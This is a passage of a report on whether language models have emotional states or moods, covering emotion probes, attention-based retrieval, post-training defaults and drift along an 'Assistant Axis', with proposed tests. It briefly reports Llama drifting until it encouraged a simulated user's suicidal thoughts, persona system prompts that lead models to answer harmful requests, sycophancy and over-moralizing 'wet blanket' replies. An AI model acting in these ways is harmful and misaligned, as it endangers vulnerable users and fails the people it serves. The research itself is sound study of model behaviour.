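Neutral topics are also where a constant state would matter most. A person who is sad all day is still sad while asking about train times, and the probe was weakest in roughly that situation. However, this is only weak evidence against a constant state, because the probe could detect only patterns captured by a weighted sum of activations. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open that a constant state exists in a more complicated form, but also suggest that the model may not need one because it can look the emotion up.

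### Retrieval by attention

Besides a key, a layer stores a *value* for every token, the information that a later token can receive from it. If *s*ⱼ is the attention score of earlier token *j*, that token's share of the layer's attention is

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)

and the later token receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share.

Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that her dog has died, and one token there has a value that carries her grief. A thousand tokens later, she asks about a recipe. The grief has no bearing on the oven temperature, so the token scores 0, like the other 999, and gets a thousandth of the attention. Then she writes that the house is very quiet. The same token now scores 8 and gets 75% of the attention, because exp(8) is about 2,981 and the other 999 tokens contribute 1 each. (The scores are invented, and a real model has many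 such calculations in each layer.)

Between the two mentions, a probe would find almost no grief in the activations, yet the model could respond as if it had tracked the grief throughout. A slow variable instead fades step by step and regains its old strength only with a new push. In the formula, the grief fades only when more text competes with it. If the conversation had grown to 10,000 tokens and the other tokens still scored 0, the share would be 23%. A real network may also favour recent tokens, and it loses the grief altogether if the passage drops out of the context window.

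Sofroniew and colleagues have some direct evidence of retrieval. They wrote 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" refers to a calm friend, the "calm" reading is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low. The model apparently resolves the reference and then retrieves that person's emotion.

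People do something similar when they remember that a colleague is in mourning and change the subject, which they can do without feeling any lasting sadness themselves. If a language model's emotional consistency relies on retrieval, it resembles keeping track of someone's mood more than being in a mood, even when the mood being tracked is the Assistant's.

Researchers could test this by preventing later tokens from attending to the passage that introduced the emotion. If the model then behaved as though the passage had never existed, it must have been retrieving the emotion from that passage each time. If the effect survived, later tokens must have copied the emotion and passed it on, which would be closer to a state that maintains itself. Ordinary text can also carry an emotion forward, because the model can read its own sad reply on the next turn.

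### Traces of the user's emotion

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) measured how long an emotion stays detectable in two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. The models wrote replies of up to 512 tokens to single messages from a collection of about 400,000 in the style of Reddit comments. Each message had a label for one of six emotions or for "neutral". Zhang and Zhong used a probe to predict the emotion of the original message from the activations at one point in the reply and the position of that point. They measured the probe's accuracy from the start of the reply to token 400.

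The emotion became harder to recover as the reply went on, but traces remained after hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner. Disgust faded faster than anger, although the models represented the two similarly. Zhang and Zhong suggest that an assistant acknowledges good news in a sentence and moves on, but spends longer soothing or explaining when someone is angry or afraid.

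The order differs from the one among the Belgian students, whose fear was brief and whose joy lasted longer. The two need not agree, because the probe detected the user's emotion, not the model's. When the user was angry, another model judged only 18% of Qwen's replies and 16% of LLaMA's to be angry too. Similarly, a nurse may speak gently to a patient for ten minutes because he is furious, without being angry herself. Zhang and Zhong warn that their curves do not imply that a model feels anything.

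Some of the traces may not track emotion. People who write angry messages tend to write about different things from people who write happy ones, so the probe could learn to guess the emotion from the topic. The topic can also persist through a reply, so one about a broken contract may still be about that contract at token 400. The labels came from a language model, and some are doubtful. The paper's example of a sad message is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

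A falling curve can also have two explanations, which an average over many replies cannot distinguish. If a probe is right in 40% of cases at token 300, the trace may have weakened in every reply, or it may have stayed strong in some replies and disappeared from the rest. ALMA's emotions fade in the first way. In the second case, fewer replies are still dealing with the user's emotion.

To find a lasting state of the model's own, researchers would have to keep the user's emotion the same and change what happens to the model. A cheerful user could accept the model's answer in one version of a conversation and reject it in another, then ask the same unrelated question, word for word, in both. If the activations still differed, and the difference faded over the following turns as the new topic continued, that difference would be a better counterpart to the slow variable than a trace of how the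 user felt.

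## Whether a language model's persistent tone is a mood

Researchers have looked for a constant emotional state inside a language model without finding one, but a model's replies can still keep the same tone for a whole conversation. Suppose Maya has been planning a family reunion with a chatbot all evening, and its last twenty replies have been subdued. The developer may have trained the model to write soberly to everybody, or the company that runs the chatbot may have told it to sound serious. Maya may have mentioned in her second message that her father died in the spring, and the replies may have been subdued ever since. Or they may have started out lively and gradually become flatter, with no message she could identify as the cause.

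Maya would see much the same replies in each case, but the cases resemble different types in Scherer's scheme. A default tone from training most resembles an affect disposition, and a manner set by instructions most resembles an interpersonal stance. A tone carried over from an earlier message could be a lingering emotion or a mood. A gradual drift in tone is the best candidate for a mood, since people often cannot identify what caused a mood.

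### Defaults from training

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a version of the model that had only gone through pretraining. They gave both versions neutral questions and emotionally difficult ones, such as how the model feels about the possibility that Anthropic will stop offering it. At the colon before each reply, they measured how closely the activations matched each emotion vector. If *r*(*e*) is the reading for emotion *e*, post-training shifted it by

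Δ(*e*) = *r*(*e*) after post-training − *r*(*e*) before post-training

The readings rose for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and fell for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". Post-training moved the model away from lively emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant, and towards quiet, mostly unpleasant ones. The vectors that rose most on neutral questions also tended to rise most on difficult ones (the shifts correlated at 0.90).

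One would expect this consistency from a disposition. A morose person is gloomy about the weather as well as about bad news, though more so about bad news. The model's shifts were likewise somewhat larger on difficult questions. Its replies changed too. When a user called it basically perfect, the pretrained version's reply described it as flattered, while the finished model's reply described it as a bit uncomfortable with such praise.

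These changes are relative, so a shift towards gloom doesn't necessarily mean that the model's tone is gloomy overall. Most of the original pattern survived post-training, since the readings before and after correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on difficult ones. The comparison assumes that each vector has the same meaning in both versions of the model.

The finished model also seems to be warm by default. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that each suggest a different emotion without naming it, such as one about a child's first steps and one about an eviction notice. The "loving" vector was active before the reply to all twelve. In eight other prompts, the user's emotion differed from the one the researchers expected in the reply. One user complained that the last answer was a waste of time, and another had just learned that honey never spoils. In all eight, "loving"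 rose substantially between the end of the user's message and the colon before the reply. The emotion readings at those two points correlated at only 0.11, so the model was not simply mirroring its users.

A tone can be both warm and gloomy, but post-training may not be the source of the warmth. When a user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because the AI understood them better, "loving" was highly active in the pretrained version too.

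Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the Assistant towards a "more measured, contemplative stance". They probably don't mean "stance" in Scherer's sense, but a stance in his sense is a serious alternative explanation of the tone. A receptionist who is warm to every guest because her employer wants her to be has adopted a stance, and someone who only met her at the desk might mistake it for her temperament. Watching her at home could show which it is. A comparable test for a language model is to ask it to write a cruel character's lines, and it need not sound warm when it does. The warm default therefore belongs to the Assistant character and not to the whole network. This makes the warmth less like a disposition but doesn't rule one out, because the Assistant is the character that users normally deal with.

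A more basic difficulty is that a model could write soberly in every conversation without having any moods at all. Its sobriety would then be a tendency to write in a certain way, whereas a morose man is often in gloomy moods.

Defaults also differ between models, much as temperaments differ between people. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the default Assistant in three models with vectors for 240 character traits. The closest traits included "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma 2 27B, "pensive" and "meticulous" in Qwen 3 32B, and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama 3.3 70B. Their method resembles one by Chen and colleagues, whose earlier work they cite as evidence that post-training can push a model's character along such directions, often in unexpected ways.

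In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that the model is by default much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. This resembles the trade-off in the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting warm emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

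The evidence on how newer models respond to questions about themselves is harder to interpret. *Emotion Probes*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that readings on 450 questions about the model's own circumstances were less negative than in earlier models, but one of its captions describes the joy readings on these questions as negative. *opus 4 7 part 3 model welfare*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had learned in training how to answer them. If that is right, a contented answer about its own situation reveals little about its general default, including its tone when it helps Maya with a seating plan.

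### Manners from instructions

A company that runs a chatbot usually puts instructions before the conversation in a *system prompt*. If the system prompt specifies a cheerful manner, the model can adopt it from the first reply, even though nothing cheerful has happened. This fits a stance well, since stances are often strategic. If the company changes the instruction, the manner can change with the next reply, which agrees with the 2005 ratings but less well with the 2022 ratings.

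Whether the strategy belongs to the company or the model should not matter much, because the receptionist's strategy can also be her employer's. It matters more that a stance is a way of dealing with somebody. If a user asks for a gloomy poem that is not addressed to anyone, the gloom in it is a literary style, not a stance.

A model's tone can also depend on who is writing, even when nobody has asked for a particular tone. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, another LessWrong commentary, emotion probes in Claude Mythos 5 showed more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when a question opened with a statement that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. This looks like a stance triggered by that introduction, much as an employee might sound happier when someone from the personnel department is asking.

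*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* provides figures for ordinary users by comparing replies to people with an unruptured brain aneurysm, some of whom were anxious about a rupture and others about the treatment.

| Model | Empathic openings, patient afraid of rupture | Empathic openings, patient afraid of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | 40% |
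| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | near zero | near zero |

GPT-5.4's lack of empathic openings looks like a fixed default. Gemini's openings varied greatly with what the patient was afraid of, and Claude's changed in the opposite direction. But Claude's result depends heavily on the measure, because when the patient feared a rupture, Claude more often validated their feelings later in the reply (51% against 38%). Responding differently to the two fears looks more like a stance than a disposition, although a disposition can also lead to different reactions in different situations.

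Some instructions change what a model is willing to do as well as its manner. Lu and colleagues used system prompts that told models to play characters likely to help with harmful requests, and the models gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the characters. Playing a character such as an extremist therefore goes well beyond an affective style, like that of a pharmacist who is cold to a customer but still fills the prescription correctly.

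### Tone carried over from earlier messages

If Maya's chatbot became subdued when she mentioned her father's death, its tone had an identifiable trigger, as an emotion does. Psychologists call the tendency of feelings to persist and influence later ones *emotional inertia*. *SCoPE* (2026) summarizes this research as finding that people's past emotional states predict their later ones, but that emotions also decay and people return to a baseline. A tone that lasted for a few replies and stayed connected to the death would resemble a lingering emotion. It would be more like a mood if it continued when the conversation turned to the menu and the music and no longer depended on the death.

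The best-known experiment on distressing text does not separate these possibilities. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's current anxiety. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. They also gave the model stories of about 300 words in which someone describes a traumatic experience, and relaxation exercises of similar length.

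| Text before the questionnaire item | Average score | Usual description of such a score in people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No or low anxiety |
| Traumatic story | 67.8 | High anxiety |
| Traumatic story and relaxation exercise | 44.4 | Moderate anxiety, close to high |

The effect was large. The average after the stories ranged from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military story, and neutral texts raised the score less. (The last average in the table should apparently be 45.3, going by the 25 individual scores in the paper, which would put it just inside the "high" range.)

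But the researchers sent each questionnaire item to the model as a separate request and repeated the whole story every time, so the model never had to carry anything from one reply to the next. This can show that the story affects the answers, but not that the effect lasts. The scores after the relaxation exercise have the same limitation, since the story was still in the prompt and the model may have responded to both texts.

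The model's questionnaire answers may not reflect its own state either. It could be answering on behalf of the narrator, as a person could after reading a first-person account of an ambush. Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor for the model's scores. The University of Zurich noted that it "remains to be seen" how the effect develops in longer conversations.

Some recent systems carry affect from turn to turn because their designers added a variable for it. In *AffAdapt* (2026), a trainee practises conversations with a virtual character whose emotional state consists of fourteen numbers. The system updates these numbers each time the trainee speaks, and they influence the character's words, voice, face and posture. The changes accumulate over the session, so one compliment is unlikely to undo the effect of ten minutes of rudeness.

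*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) compares an agent that has such a variable with one that computes its affect from scratch at each turn. The first agent's affect persisted and recovered after hostile messages, while the second showed no recovery and no *hysteresis* (dependence on past states as well as present input). For example, two people may react differently to the same joke because one has had a terrible morning.

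The control agent could hardly have shown hysteresis, because its affect at one turn was not used to calculate its affect at the next. An ordinary language model, by contrast, still has the earlier conversation in its context window, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a model without the added variable has anything like a mood. AffAdapt and the agent with the variable, like ALMA, have a slow affective state because somebody programmed one.

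### Drift over a long conversation

Lu and colleagues have measured drift in language models most directly. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and an oracle, and recorded a model's average activations while it answered questions in each role. If **d** is the average for the default Assistant and **r** is the average over the roles that the model fully adopted, the *Assistant Axis* is

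**a** = **d** − **r**

The researchers then measured how far the model's activations extend along this axis during a reply. A high value means the model is close to its usual character.

Another model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern with each of the three models that played the user.

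The drift has several features of a mood. It built up over a number of turns, nobody asked for it, and it affected what the models did. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The researchers could reduce such behaviour by keeping the activations above a threshold τ on the axis. If **h** is the activations and **v** the direction of the axis, they changed **h** as follows:

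**h** → **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

The formula leaves the value unchanged when it is above τ and raises it to τ when it is below. Capping the activations at several layers reduced harmful answers to the requests with harmful characters by nearly 60%, without making the models worse at other tasks. A model's place on the axis therefore contributes to its behaviour.

However, the axis does not measure affect as such. In Qwen, the traits near the Assistant end include "transparent" and "grounded", and those at the far end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". When the researchers steered Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant, the models wrote mystical, poetic prose. A person can become gloomy without changing character, but these models took on a different character. In Scherer's terms, this looks more like a change of dispositions than a change of mood.

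Lu and colleagues also found that the drift away from the Assistant was triggered by messages such as emotional disclosures or demands that the model reflect on its own nature, while practical requests kept models near it. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. This is evidence against a mood, because a gloomy person stays gloomy for a while even when asked a practical question.

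The same content accounted for only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's place on the axis depends mostly on the latest message and less on where it was before. They may be right, but the two figures don't establish this, because messages within a conversation resemble one another. Someone who has discussed her loneliness for ten turns will probably mention it again in the eleventh. Her latest message would then predict a reply far from the Assistant whether the model was reacting to that message alone or to all eleven.

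Researchers could separate the two influences by estimating

*p*(*t*) = *α* *p*(*t* − 1) + *β* *m*(*t*) + error

where *p*(*t*) is the place of reply *t* on the axis and *m*(*t*) is the place that the latest user message would lead to if it came first in a conversation. If *α* is close to zero, the model has no inertia and only seems to drift because the user does. If *α* is well above zero, something carries over from the earlier conversation, as a mood would. The estimate would be most informative in conversations where the user abruptly changes the subject.

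### Tests that would separate the candidates

The following tests are this report's own and do not come from Scherer or from the studies of language models. Each starts with a model whose tone has been subdued for many replies. Each cell gives the result expected if that tone is of the type named in the column.

| Test | Disposition | Stance | Lingering emotion | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new conversation | Tone returns | Tone returns only with the same instruction or person | Tone is gone | Tone is gone |
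| Delete the message that seems to have triggered the tone | No change | No change, unless that message set the manner | Tone is mostly gone | Little change |
| Change the subject | No change | No change | Tone weakens quickly | Tone fades slowly |
| Ask for another tone | Wording changes for as long as the request applies | Manner changes completely | Wording changes, but the view of the event does not | Wording changes, but judgments remain gloomy |
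| Let another person take over | No change | Tone changes | Little change if the event still matters | Little change |
| Ask about new, unrelated events | Same judgments as in any conversation | Same judgments as usual | Mostly the same judgments as usual | Gloomier judgments than usual |

A researcher can identify the trained default by starting a new conversation, because the other three depend on text that is no longer there. If the chatbot keeps notes on its users, the researcher has to delete those too. A person can carry a bad mood from one meeting to the next, but a model can only have a mood within a single conversation. The state would therefore be tied to one encounter, which is typical of a stance, even if that conversation is all the model has to go on.

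Deleting the trigger is more complicated than it looks. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text, so any mood it has must come from something in the conversation. That does not exclude low event focus, because the tone may depend slightly on many messages and heavily on none. Let *T* be a rating of the tone of the next reply and *T*ⱼ the rating when message *j* is missing. The share of the most influential message is

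*c* = max |*T* − *T*ⱼ| / Σⱼ |*T* − *T*ⱼ|

With twenty messages, *c* ranges from 0.05, if all of them affect the tone equally, to 1, if only one does. For Maya's chatbot, *c* would be near 1 if it was still responding to the news about her father, and near 0.05 if it was in something like a mood. If she had mentioned her father three times, the researcher would have to remove all three mentions together, because any mention left in could make up for those removed. If deleting the whole conversation doesn't change the tone, the tone is a default and *c* is meaningless.

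The conversation includes the model's own earlier replies. After ten subdued replies, an eleventh may be subdued only because the model continues the style of the text. None of Scherer's types covers this kind of continuation. A researcher could test for it by rewriting the earlier replies in a livelier style without changing their content. If the next reply became livelier too, she would still need to find out whether the subdued style had affected anything besides style.

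The most useful test is therefore to ask about something new. After the long conversation, the researcher could ask for a number between 0 and 100, such as the percentage chance that a stranger's new café will survive its first year, because a number leaves little room for style. She would need many such questions and a comparison with an equally long but neutral conversation, since length alone might affect the answers. If the subdued conversation led to lower estimates for cafés, exams and football teams that had nothing to do with Maya, the tone would have the influence on judgment that psychologists have looked for in human moods.

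This test would be stronger if researchers first asked the model to write cheerfully. Developers train models to follow instructions, so the wording will probably become cheerful whatever the underlying state is. If the wording changes but the model's estimates stay low, a stance is a poor explanation. If the estimates return to normal along with the wording, a stance or a continued style explains the result at least as well as a mood does.

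One experiment by Lu and colleagues comes close to the test with new events. They had models play a role and answer a question, then made an unrelated harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the models answered the request harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. So a state that began with one subject was associated with behaviour on another. But the state came from an explicit instruction, and the particular role mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. The experiment measured the models' willingness to do harm, not whether they judged the world more gloomily.

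### A mood without feelings

Someone could object that none of these tests can detect a mood, because Scherer defines moods by the "subjective feelings" that predominate in them. A model that passed every test might still feel nothing, and so have no mood by his definition.

The objection that a language model feels nothing is stronger for moods than for emotions. The words "or most" in Scherer's definition of emotion leave room for an episode without feeling, but his definition of mood requires certain feelings to predominate. If a model feels nothing, it has no mood by this definition, however long its gloomy replies continue.

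The objection affects the four kinds of tone differently. In the 2022 grid, Scherer rates feeling as "none" only for dispositions, so a trained default could match the profile of a disposition without any feeling at the time. But the objection still applies to the emotional episodes behind a disposition. An irritable man is irritable because he often gets angry, and his anger involves feeling.

The best reply is to accept the objection and claim only that the tests can show a state with the effects of a mood, not a mood in Scherer's full sense. Such a state might be a lasting predominance of gloomy representations that also lowers the model's estimates for cafés and exams. This claim is still useful, because someone asking a chatbot whether to open a café needs to know if an earlier conversation about a funeral has affected the advice, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

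The smaller claim also depends less on a constant emotional state, which researchers have not found. A gloomy bias that the model recomputed from the conversation at every token could affect Maya's reunion plans as much as a constant one. But if the model used the information about her father's death only when it was relevant, its estimates for cafés and exams would stay the same.
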